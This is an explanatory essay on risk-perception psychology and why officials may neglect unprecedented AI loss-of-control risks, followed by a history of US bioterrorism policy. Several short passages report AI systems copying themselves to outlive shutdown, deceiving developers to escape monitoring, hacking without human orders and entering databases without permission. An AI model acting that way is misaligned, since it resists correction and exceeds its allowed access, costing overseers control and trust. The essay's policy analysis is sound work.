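# Risk perception psychology and why policymakers neglect AI risks without precedent

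## Which AI risks do officials act on, and what is the psychological explanation?

Risk perception research is the branch of psychology that studies how people judge dangers and how far their judgements depart from the statistics. Political scientists and lawyers use it because governments regulate partly in response to what voters and officials fear. Governments have acted sooner and done more to stop people from using artificial intelligence (AI) to make a biological weapon or break into computer systems than to prevent people from losing control of the AI itself. One psychological explanation is that officials, meaning elected politicians, their staff, civil servants and military officers, may respond most readily to dangers that they can remember, that frighten them, that they can blame on somebody and that could strike while they are still in office. Loss of control seems to lack most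 of these features.

### The kinds of risk

Misuse risk is the risk that people will use AI to do harm. Criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a government-backed expert assessment (press release published by AAP as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*). Biological misuse is still mostly a fear, but that fear led several companies to add safeguards to new models in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon.

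Loss of control occurs when AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily restore it. This can happen without anyone wanting it to. For example, a system might copy itself onto outside computers and keep running after its developer has tried to switch it off.

Gradual disempowerment is the slow form of loss of control, in which people hand over decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. For example, banks, courts and ministries might each let AI systems make a few more decisions every year because the systems are cheaper and usually right. After some decades, they might have no staff left who could do the work without AI. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could end in catastrophe without a sudden leap in AI capabilities or an openly hostile system. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios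 for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted.

An unprecedented risk is the risk of a kind of event that has never happened, such as a war in which two countries fire nuclear weapons at each other. There are no past cases to remember or to estimate a frequency from. Whether a risk counts as unprecedented can depend on how broadly the kind of event is defined. Nobody has started an epidemic with AI's help, but there have been biological attacks, so the risk of such an epidemic is unprecedented only under the narrower definition.

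Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, looked for the nearest historical precedent for each risk and found closer matches for some than for others. For biological misuse, Chin chose the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States and infected 17 others. For cyberattack, Chin chose Stuxnet, a computer worm that reportedly put about 1,000 centrifuges out of action at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Both were attacks of the kind that officials now fear, but without AI. For a sudden loss of control, Chin chose the Chilean military coup of 1973, and for a gradual one, the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped to wipe almost $1 trillion off American share values before prices rebounded, all in under half an hour. These last two are fairly loose analogies, so remembering the coup, for instance,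 does not give an official an example of an AI system escaping control.

### What governments have done

The clearest recent measure against AI misuse is a national policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which the United States issued on 5 November 2026. Laboratories order this DNA from companies that build it to a requested sequence, and officials worry that AI will help somebody turn such orders into a dangerous pathogen. Researchers with federal funding must now buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers, who have to verify their customers and check orders for risky sequences. 王 (2026) explained in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, drawing on coverage in the journal *Science*, that the policy turns a voluntary practice into a requirement in stages over 340 days.

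Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pointed out that the policy only requires suppliers to screen sequences of 50 base pairs or more, so an attacker could order shorter pieces from different companies and join them. The policy also does not cover privately funded buyers or machines already in laboratories, and it gives NIST, a standards agency, a great deal of work without matching funding. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, looks to Congress to cover the remaining buyers.

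Even so, screening has survived a change of party in the White House. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for screening as a condition of federal research funding. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 but directed officials in May to revise the screening rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the momentum to bipartisan national security concerns, support from an industry that wants the rules written into law, and incidents involving biosecurity. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have parallel efforts. Only part of Hopkins's explanation is psychological. Memorable incidents fit a theory about recall, but industry support would make regulation easier for any politician, regardless of what they remember or fear.

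One recent federal step on cyberattacks was weaker because it was not binding. A White House AI task force made recommendations on who should be liable for such attacks, according to a think-tank bulletin that Newsroom America listed in November 2026.

Against this stand the measures that do name loss of control. The most developed is California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law on 29 September 2025. It covers developers of "frontier" models, defined as models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. According to the statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion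 of damage to property, through a frontier model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

On paper, California's legislators treated loss of control as seriously as weapons, but the law's details treat the two less equally. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but loss of control counts as one on its own only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, provided that this makes catastrophe materially more likely. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*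 that the law did not cover the first AI hacks of 2026 in which no human gave the order. Gradual disempowerment cannot qualify as a catastrophic risk, because the law's definition requires a single incident.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, likewise treats loss of control as one of four systemic risks. Chin lists the other three as cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies choose whether to sign the Code, but the AI Act, the law behind it, imposes duties on them either way. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce those duties. In the US Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that, if passed, would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems for loss of control,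 among other dangers.

Officials therefore neglect loss of control only to a degree, if at all, and they have been acting on it more. New York and Illinois have followed California in passing laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) notes that risks which were hypothetical when California passed SB 53 have since become documented concerns, with models finding and exploiting unknown software flaws and getting into outside databases without permission. In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to draw up recommendations on emergency "kill switches" and on auditors who would work inside AI companies.

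The remaining difference is in the type of action. The DNA policy directs suppliers to take a specific step at a specific point to stop a particular crime. California's law mostly requires companies to write down how they will manage risk and to report when things go wrong. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that the law sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release. That is true for both biological weapons and loss of control. Misuse gets more protection largely because governments can also act outside the AI industry, on DNA suppliers, while loss of control has no such obvious point of intervention. Some of the contrast may therefore come from differences between the problems themselves and have little to do with anyone's psychology.

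### Three meanings of neglect

Policymakers neglect a risk when they give it less attention than its expected harm warrants. Expected harm is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a billion deaths has the same expected harm as the certainty of a million. There is no agreed probability that humans will lose control of AI, so any claim that policymakers neglect this risk depends on someone's estimate of how much attention it warrants.

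People who accuse policymakers of neglecting AI risks also tend to conflate three different failures. An official may not believe in the risk, and put the chance of losing control of AI at close to zero. Another may believe in it but rank it below terrorism, China or the price of electricity. A third may rank it near the top and still do nothing, because they lack the tools, the party leadership is hostile, or there is no reward for acting. Surveys can measure belief and ranking, and researchers put such questions to national security practitioners in 2026. The evidence for action is in statutes, budgets and staff numbers. It is a mistake to infer one of the three from another. Legislators who have passed few laws on AI may still believe in the risk, and a senator who talks about extinction in interviews may never have voted for anything that would reduce it.

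The parts of the psychological explanation apply to different failures. Officials who struggle to recall examples of a risk should be less likely to believe in it, and those who don't fear it should rank it lower among their priorities. Short terms of office could keep even a fully convinced politician from acting.

### Sunstein's comparison of terrorism and climate change

This explanation builds on earlier work outside AI. In *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked why the United States had responded aggressively to terrorism but done very little about climate change.

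Sunstein first ruled out affordability as the reason the United States fought terrorism but not climate change. He reported that the Iraq War had cost the United States alone more than the Kyoto Protocol would have, so the country could have paid for the treaty. (Kyoto was the 1997 treaty that limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions; the United States signed it but never ratified it.) The comparison is informative but rough, because the United States had several motives for the war besides terrorism, and few people foresaw the war's cost when it began, whereas opponents of Kyoto already had estimates of what the treaty would cost.

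Sunstein then proposed that Americans were weighing costs against benefits by intuition. They believed that strong measures against terrorism would soon bring them large benefits at an acceptable cost, but that strong measures against climate change would do little for Americans in the near future, so they were unwilling to pay much for them. Given those beliefs, their choices made sense. Sunstein called this "bounded rationality", meaning that people reason towards their goals, but with limited information and mental shortcuts that can mislead them.

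Mental shortcuts shape these beliefs. One is the availability heuristic, judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. After 11 September 2001, every American had an example of terrorism. Another is probability neglect: when an outcome stirs strong emotion, people focus on how terrible it would be and barely consider how likely it is. A third is outrage, which terrorists provoke but a warming atmosphere does not. A fourth is myopia, giving little weight to the distant future. All of these pushed Americans towards action on terrorism and relative indifference on climate.

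Sunstein predicted from this that Americans would support significant steps on climate change only if they saw the costs as acceptably low, or if new information, perhaps from a conspicuous incident, persuaded them that they had much to gain fairly soon.

The argument rests on two cases that differ in dozens of ways, and no experiment separates the four factors. It is also about the American public, so applying it to officials requires assuming either that they think like other people or that they do what voters want. Either assumption could be true of a government without the other.

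### How far the comparison fits AI

If we compare misuse to terrorism and loss of control to climate change, the factors match roughly as follows.

| Factor | Terrorism | Climate change in 2007 | AI misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | 11 September 2001 | No event on that scale | Anthrax letters, Stuxnet | Loose analogies; minor incidents since 2026 |
| Strong emotion | A vivid attack | Slow and diffuse harm | A vivid epidemic or blackout | Vivid in fiction; abstract in most briefings |
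| Outrage | Named attackers | No one intends it | A terrorist, criminal or hostile state | An AI system, a careless company or no one |
| Myopia | The next attack could come any day | Most benefits decades away | Criminals use the tools now | Timing in dispute |

The habits of national security work reinforce the pattern in the third row. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing for policymakers from the Federation of American Scientists, uses a standard scheme that breaks risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence, and defines threat as "who acts and why". An analyst can readily answer those questions for a terrorist group, but they are hard to answer for gradual disempowerment, which Chin classes as unintentional and as the product of many interacting systems. The scheme can be adapted, since the briefing also suggests that policymakers ask whether the actor is a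 human, a human working with AI or an autonomous system.

The analogy between climate change and loss of control of AI is weakest on evidence. By 2007 climate scientists had more than a century of temperature readings, a rising curve of carbon dioxide and a physical theory that connected them. Loss of control has almost no record, only a handful of incidents, some laboratory tests, and arguments about what more capable systems would do. Sunstein could plausibly trace inaction on climate to bias, but an official who doubts the arguments about AI, even mistakenly, could just be responding to thin evidence.

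Climate and AI policy also differ in cost. A serious climate policy raises prices for nearly everyone who drives or heats a house. Rules for frontier AI fall first on a few very large companies, although officials may think that losing a lead over China would harm the whole country. Sunstein's first condition therefore implies that cheap measures should pass before expensive ones. California's disclosure law fits this pattern, because it requires companies to provide documents but doesn't restrict what they build. His second condition, a conspicuous incident, was not met until 2026.

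Finally, loss of control can be gradual or sudden. Gradual disempowerment resembles climate change because the benefits come early, the harm builds slowly and no one intends it. A sudden loss of control looks more like an attack by an AI system, so Sunstein's reasoning implies that it would provoke a stronger reaction.

Applied to AI, the argument rests on four testable claims. The first is that officials take a danger more seriously when they can recall a past case. Evidence that governments have often prepared seriously for unprecedented disasters would weaken this claim. The second is that officials act on what frightens them. Human extinction is about as frightening an outcome as anyone can describe, and probability neglect should lead officials to do too much about it, so this claim holds only if loss of control somehow fails to frighten them. The third is that intended harms draw a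 stronger response than agentless hazards, which no identifiable person or group intends. The fourth is that politicians avoid making sacrifices now for benefits that arrive after they leave office. If officials expect the danger within a few years, a short time horizon no longer explains why they wait.

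## Why does a danger with no precedent seem small?

People have never lost control of an advanced AI system with catastrophic results. Because nobody can remember such a disaster, officials may doubt that one will happen. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have studied how memory affects judgements of risk, mostly by asking people about things researchers could count.

### Judging by what comes to mind

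In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) introduced the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. It usually works, because common things are easier to remember than rare ones, but it misleads people when something other than frequency, such as fame or drama, makes the examples memorable.

In their best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first letter of an English word or as the third. All five are more common in third place, but words that start with a given letter are much easier to think of. For most of the letters, 105 of the participants chose first place. The median estimate for each letter was that it appeared first twice as often as third. In another version of the experiment, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

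They found the same error with names. People listened to a list of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 people who then judged which sex had more names, 80 wrongly chose the one with the famous names.

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) applied the idea to 41 causes of death in the United States. The researchers asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, which cause in each of 106 pairs killed more people. Strokes killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes.

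In a later experiment, the researchers asked people to estimate how many people each cause killed a year. As a guide, they told one group that car accidents killed 50,000. The table gives that group's average estimates (geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme answers).

| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 0 | 88 |
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
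| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
| Floods | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

People overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. Anyone who is unsure and guesses towards the middle would make some of these errors, but the errors also followed the news. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that over 184 days a local newspaper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was more common. Causes that the newspaper covered heavily tended to get higher estimates than other causes that were about as common, with a correlation of just under 0.6. Telling people about these biases did not help them correct their answers.

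Pachur (2024) argues in *The perception of dramatic risks* that people misjudge risks because media coverage is biased, rather than because their thinking is. If that is right, people draw reasonable conclusions from an unrepresentative sample of news, and officials who read different briefings would form different beliefs.

The smallpox estimate is evidence that people don't simply ignore dangers they haven't seen. No American had died of smallpox since 1949, but people still estimated that it killed 88 a year. But smallpox had plenty of precedent. People had heard of it, and the researchers had just put it on a list of things that kill people.

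These experiments also did not show whether the errors arise because people notice how easily examples come to mind or just because they remember more of them. To separate the two explanations, Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, asked 40 students at a German university to describe either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively, or unassertively, and then to rate their own assertiveness out of ten. The students found it easy to think of six examples but hard to think of twelve. Those who described six assertive acts rated themselves at 6.3 on average, while those who described twelve gave themselves only 5.2, despite having twice as much evidence. The pattern reversed for unassertive acts, with average ratings of 5.2 after six examples and 6.2 after twelve. The students apparently took the difficulty of finding examples as a sign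 that the trait was not typical of them.

That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but a second experiment with 158 students reproduced it. In a third, the researchers played music and told students that it affected how easily they would remember such occasions. Students who could attribute the ease or difficulty to the music did not treat it as evidence about themselves.

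Later researchers have questioned both the explanation and the finding. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) used a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, to examine whether ease really produces the effect. A critic has suggested on the blog Replication Index that Schwarz's results may be difficult to replicate. If the finding holds, a short list of examples could be worse than none. An official who tries to list cases of AI escaping human control and gets stuck after two minor ones might decide that the danger is remote, even if no one could have named two a year earlier.

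### Learning the odds from experience

People also get a sense of risk from long stretches in which nothing goes wrong. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested whether learning from experience leads to different choices than reading the odds. They gave 100 students in Israel choices between two gambles for real money. Half read a description of the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before making one choice that counted.

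One of the six problems resembles a decision about insurance. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who read the odds, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who learned by pressing buttons. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Students who read the odds chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while those who pressed buttons chose as if rare outcomes were less likely.

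Much of the reason is that students stopped sampling early. They drew a median of 15 outcomes per problem across both buttons, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In a problem with a 10% chance of winning 32 points, 18 of the 25 students in the sampling group never saw the win. Small samples often underrepresent rare outcomes. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of some outcome, they will see it twice on average, but about 392 of them will see it once or never, and only about 323 will see it more than twice.

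Researchers disagree about whether sampling error explains the whole gap. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that it does. On their account, people who never meet a rare event have been unlucky in their evidence and need not have misjudged it. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, maintain that sampling error doesn't fully explain why people underweight rare events. The answer affects the remedy. Better statistics would correct sampling error, though nobody has them for loss of control of AI, and they might not persuade someone who underweights rare events even when the sample is accurate.

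In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, Weber (2006) used this work to explain why climate change worried the public and officials less than it worried climate scientists. She argued that living through bad outcomes makes people feel at risk much more effectively than reading about them does. Most Americans had not lived through any serious and noticeable harm from climate change. Some climate scientists had watched it happen in the Arctic or on Pacific islands, and their training also made them more willing to trust statistics and models.

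Weber's account also covers overreaction. People give recent events more weight than older ones, so a rare disaster causes too little concern in most years and too much just after it strikes. Applying the button-pressing results to climate policy is an inference, because governments employ people to read statistics, while students in a laboratory have to rely on what they see. But a similar gap could exist in AI between researchers who regularly watch models deceive their testers and a minister who only reads a summary.

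### A disaster that is missing from a 30-year career

Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, regardless of what happened in earlier years. The probability that it will not happen during an official's 30-year career is 0.99^30, or about 74%. Most officials will therefore retire without having experienced it, but there is still a 26% chance that it will happen during a successor's 30-year career.

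What should an official conclude from 30 quiet years? The simplest method is to divide the number of disasters by the number of years, which gives zero. An alternative is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. It starts by treating every possible probability, from 0 to 100%, as equally plausible, and then adjusts for the evidence. In practice this means adding one imaginary disaster and one imaginary quiet year to the record:

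estimated probability = (disasters + 1) / (years + 2)

After 30 quiet years the answer is 1/32, or about 3%. The table compares the two methods for officials with different luck.

| Disasters in 30 years | Share of careers | Estimate from raw frequency | Estimate from Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 0% | 3.1% |
| One | 22% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Two or more | 4% | 6.7% or more | 9.4% or more |

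The raw frequency is exactly right, at 1%, when averaged over many careers. But an official who goes by experience alone will either ignore the disaster or think it at least three times as likely as it is, the pattern Weber described. Officials who serve at the same time have also lived through mostly the same events. In most periods hardly anyone in the government will have experienced the disaster, so colleagues won't correct one another's mistake.

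Laplace's rule shows that the absence of past cases doesn't justify an estimate of zero, but it is a poor guide to any particular danger. It gives every event that hasn't happened in 30 years, including an alien invasion, the same 1/32 chance of happening in the next year. Anyone who listed a hundred such events would have to expect about three of them each year. The estimate also depends on which years are counted. Two thousand years without a catastrophic loss of control of AI would give 1/2,002, but nearly all of those years passed before anyone had built a computer. Counting only the four years since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 gives 1/6. Choosing between these figures requires some view of how AI systems work and what they could do, which past frequency can't provide.

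### Catastrophes that nobody can learn from

A record without disasters is even less informative about human extinction. Whether the yearly chance of extinction over the past 30 years was 1% or one in a million, anyone alive to look back would see 30 years without an extinction. Philosophers disagree about how far to discount the record for this reason, but it can't reassure people the way 30 years without a flood can reassure someone who lives beside a river. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, note that people who judge probability by counting past cases will tend to give too little weight to human extinction.

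Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, built a theory of policy on this problem. The title refers to the "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each of them gains by taking more. Societies can solve that problem through experience: the catch falls, people notice, and they agree on limits. Wiener argued that rare global catastrophes, which he called "uncommons" risks, don't allow this. He named three causes of neglect:

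- The "unavailability heuristic" is the availability heuristic in reverse: people have no examples to recall, so they give the danger too little thought.
- "Mass numbing" is the failure of concern to grow in proportion to the number of potential victims.
- "Underdeterrence" occurs when the threat of punishment or lawsuits fails to restrain those who create the danger, for example because no courts would be left to hear the case.

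Wiener thought the inability to learn from a mistake was a better reason for precaution than uncertainty, the reason people usually give. A government that is unsure whether a new pesticide harms bees can approve it in one region, monitor the hives and ban it if the bees die. It can tolerate this uncertainty because the mistake is reversible. After a global catastrophe, there might be no government left to change the rules.

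Wiener's argument applies only to losses of control from which people could not recover. These include gradual disempowerment, in which by definition people can no longer take back the decisions they have handed over. If instead an AI system escaped from a company's servers and engineers shut it down a week later, governments could learn from the incident as they learn from plane crashes.

The fact that nobody can learn from an extinction also doesn't help governments choose which catastrophes to prepare for, because it's true of every extinction scenario, plausible or not. Wiener warned that badly chosen precautions could cause a different catastrophe. Sunstein (2006), in *The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change*, similarly argued that nobody can be cautious about everything, because there are risks on all sides. Slowing AI development, for example,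 might delay medical advances or help a rival country. Whether it's worth doing depends on the probabilities, which were what people disagreed about in the first place.

Wiener also expected experts to worry more than the public about uncommons risks, whereas the public tends to worry more about dangers it has experienced. This pattern fits Weber's account of climate change. The experts' greater worry does not prove them right, because people who already fear a catastrophe are more likely to make a career of studying it.

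Partial experience can mislead people too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, argued in a 2008 book chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, that people who have lived through small hazards treat them as the upper limit of what could happen. His main evidence was Robert Kates's 1962 finding that flood plain managers focused on losses up to the size of recent floods and had trouble imagining anything worse. Yudkowsky also cited research on dams and levees, which make floods less frequent but encourage people to take fewer precautions. When a flood does get through, it does so much more damage that the average yearly loss goes up.

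If this is true of AI, minor incidents should make loss of control easier for officials to believe in, because they would have something to remember. But the incidents might also lead officials to expect nothing worse from loss of control than a few days of disruption and an embarrassed company. The evidence from flood plains is weak support for such a general claim, however, and a small accident can equally lead people to imagine a large one.

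### What the experiments leave open

None of these experiments involved an event without precedent. Researchers knew that people's answers were wrong because they could count letters, deaths and the outcomes of gambles. Tversky and Kahneman extended their theory to unique events, but they described that part of their paper as speculation and accepted that nobody can know the true probability of such an event. So we can't show that an official underestimates the chance of losing control of AI in the way that researchers showed people overestimated deaths from botulism.

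The results also vary with the task. People who judged causes of death overestimated the rare ones, while people who pressed buttons behaved as if rare outcomes hardly existed. Both results make sense because the first group had a list of named dangers in front of them, and many in the second group had never seen the rare outcome. An official who hears from experts about loss of control over AI has a description, as the first group did, but no agreed odds or deaths to report.

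A more serious problem is that availability can explain too much fear as easily as too little. Tversky and Kahneman thought people who dwell on a terrible outcome may come to see it as more likely than it is. We can therefore say that officials ignored a danger because no examples came to mind, or that they panicked because a vivid one did. The explanation is useful only if researchers measure how available the danger is before they look at how officials responded. Lichtenstein and colleagues came close to this by counting newspaper reports, and the correlation they found is better evidence than any explanation fitted to a policy afterwards.

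The argument that memory makes officials neglect the risk of losing control of AI is therefore plausible but indirect. Only one part of it doesn't depend on psychology: because such disasters are rare, most people who rely on their own careers will have no experience of one, however rationally they think.

### Dangers that people can picture but not remember

People can take a danger seriously without remembering one like it. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when past cases seem irrelevant, people try to construct a story that leads from the present to the event. The event seems probable if they find a compelling story, and impossible or very unlikely if they can't think of a reasonable one. Their judgment then depends on imaginability, or how easily they can picture an event they don't remember. Films and government exercises can give people that picture.

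A danger with no precedent seems larger if its story is simple. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people imagine futures in which one or two obvious things change and everything else stays the same. An AI-assisted epidemic is easy to imagine this way, since a terrorist asks a chatbot for help, makes a virus and releases it. Gradual disempowerment is harder to imagine because banks, courts, armies and voters must all change over decades in response to each other, and no single step looks like a disaster.

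A sudden loss of control falls somewhere between the two. Many people can picture it ending with machines in charge but have little idea how it would start. An official who asks how a program on a server could hurt anyone is asking for the missing steps. Tversky and Kahneman also suggested, without testing the idea, that chess players may think their opponents have less initiative than they do themselves. If so, and if people think about AI systems the same way, they will imagine switching off a dangerous system but not that it might have prepared for the attempt.

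Specific details make a story more convincing, even though each added detail makes it less likely to be true. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break off. The second group gave higher probabilities, although an invasion of Poland was only one of the ways relations could break off. In another study, business students would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on their flight home from Thailand but only $7.44 for insurance on the whole trip, including that flight.

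People who warn about loss of control often argue that it could happen in many different ways and that nobody can say which. That is a good reason to think it more probable than any one scenario, but it gives listeners nothing to picture. A single detailed scenario is more persuasive, but officials may prepare only for that scenario, or dismiss the whole danger when they find a flaw in it.

The theory therefore predicts that officials will find some unprecedented dangers easier to believe in than others. They should find an AI-assisted epidemic much easier to believe in than gradual disempowerment, with a sudden loss of control in between. If surveys found that officials considered all three equally likely, availability could not explain why governments have done more about AI-assisted epidemics.

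## Did past attacks put bioterrorism and cyberattack on the agenda?

American policy on bioterrorism and cyberattack began before the first serious attacks, which is earlier than we would expect if officials act on what they can remember. Presidents and their staff took up these dangers partly because of a novel, a film and several exercises, although the largest sums of money came only after real attacks.

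### Bioterrorism before the anthrax letters

The first serious bioterrorist attack in the United States was the anthrax letters of autumn 2001. In an earlier attack, in 1984, a group in Oregon put salmonella in restaurant salad bars to keep people from voting in a local election. Doctors diagnosed 751 cases of food poisoning, but no one died. *Bioterrorism* (2001), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes the attack and what the government did over the following years. Between 1989 and 1996 Congress passed several laws to keep chemical and biological weapons away from groups and individuals. For 1997 it authorized $97 million to train and equip local emergency services.

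The best-known attack of that period was chemical. In March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. The group had also attempted at least nine biological attacks, with anthrax or the microbe that causes botulism. All of them failed, and nobody noticed at the time, according to MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998). An official could take these attempts as proof either that terrorists wanted biological weapons or that even a determined group couldn't make them work.

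A thriller may have helped persuade President Clinton of the first view. Richard Preston's 1997 novel *The Cobra Event* is about a deranged scientist who tests an engineered virus on people in New York. At a retreat that year, a molecular biologist urged Clinton to read it, according to Michael Crowley's review of the book *Germs*. In April 1998 Clinton met scientists and cabinet members to discuss bioterrorism. The terrorism scholar Martha Crenshaw, quoted in TIME, wrote that he held the meeting because he had read the novel. His administration then asked Congress for about $300 million to stockpile antibiotics, speed up vaccine research and train local authorities.

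Critics complained that officials were basing the budget on fiction. C. J. Peters, a leading virus expert at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), told MIT Technology Review that there was "no way in hell" Preston's virus would work. He estimated that Ebola, Lassa and similar viruses killed around 6,000 people a year worldwide, though the true number could be ten times higher. By comparison, tuberculosis killed 3 million people a year.

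In January 1999, two New York Times reporters told Clinton they had heard many rumours about how he became interested in these threats, and asked him for his own account. In *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad*, Clinton (1999) first cited real attacks on the World Trade Center in 1993, the Tokyo subway, Oklahoma City and the American embassies in Africa. He then turned to the Soviet Union's old weapons programmes. Only after these did he mention Preston's *The Cobra Event* and another novel, about terrorists who shut down telephone networks. He said that novelists who imagine the future are "sometimes" right. He added that his national security adviser had just reminded him that he started raising the subject six years earlier, well before Preston's book came out.

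This account doesn't settle the matter, because a president has good reason to play down a thriller's influence when reporters ask about it. But it fits the dates of the earlier laws. The novel probably gave Clinton a clear picture of a danger he already believed in, and may have prompted the 1998 meeting. None of the real attacks he listed was biological, so he still had to imagine terrorists using a biological weapon.

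The CDC also held a workshop in August 1998 that produced its first contingency plans for an anthrax attack, according to *Public Health in the Time of Bioterrorism* (Perkins, Popovic and Yeskey, 2002). The most famous rehearsal for a bioterrorist attack was Dark Winter, which several research institutes ran at Andrews Air Force Base in June 2001. Former officials played the National Security Council, with former senator Sam Nunn as president, and had to respond to a smallpox attack that began in Oklahoma City. They had too little vaccine and no good way to tell who was infected. After two simulated weeks, smallpox had reached 25 states and killed 1,000 people.

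An exercise like Dark Winter gives people something close to a memory of an attack. The players spend two days making decisions and watching them fail, which is closer to Weber's account of learning from experience than to reading a briefing. But the organizers chose how fast the disease spread and how much vaccine there was, so the players learned what would happen if those assumptions were right.

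By September 2001, bioterrorism was on the agenda, but preparation was patchy. GAO published its review on 28 September, a few days before doctors in Florida recognized the first anthrax case. The auditors noted that experts still disagreed about whether an attack was likely. They found that agencies kept separate lists of the germs they were preparing for and that hospitals seldom took part in training.

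### What the anthrax letters changed

Spending on biological defence rose immediately after the anthrax letters. The yearly figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007). They exclude BioShield, a fund for buying vaccines and drugs that received $3.4 billion in 2004 and 2005. The civilian figures are the totals minus the Defense Department's share. Fiscal 2002 began on 1 October 2001.

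| Fiscal year | All agencies | Civilian agencies |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1,327 | 593 |
| 2002 | 4,970 | 3,924 |
| 2003 | 5,604 | 4,551 |
| 2004 | 6,321 | 5,075 |
| 2005 | 7,040 | 5,705 |
| 2006 | 6,722 | 5,043 |
| 2007 | 6,222 | 4,816 |

Civilian spending rose more than sixfold in one year and was still about eight times its 2001 level in 2007. The real jump was probably larger, because the 2001 figure includes $175 million for the Postal Service that looks like emergency money for dealing with the letters.

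The anthrax letters don't fully explain the spending on bioterrorism. They arrived within weeks of 11 September, when Congress was ready to pay for almost anything that might stop terrorists, so budget figures can't separate the effects of the two attacks. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, also describes federal spending on preparedness as already rising when President Bush signed a $2.9 billion bioterrorism bill in January 2002.

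Much of the money also had other uses. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, counted $78.8 billion of civilian biodefence funding over 14 years, including the amount proposed for 2014. Only $13.9 billion was for programmes with no other purpose. The rest also paid for things like hospital readiness and basic research on infectious disease. Hospitals and scientists had reasons to support these programmes whether or not they feared terrorists, which may help explain why spending stayed high long after the attack.

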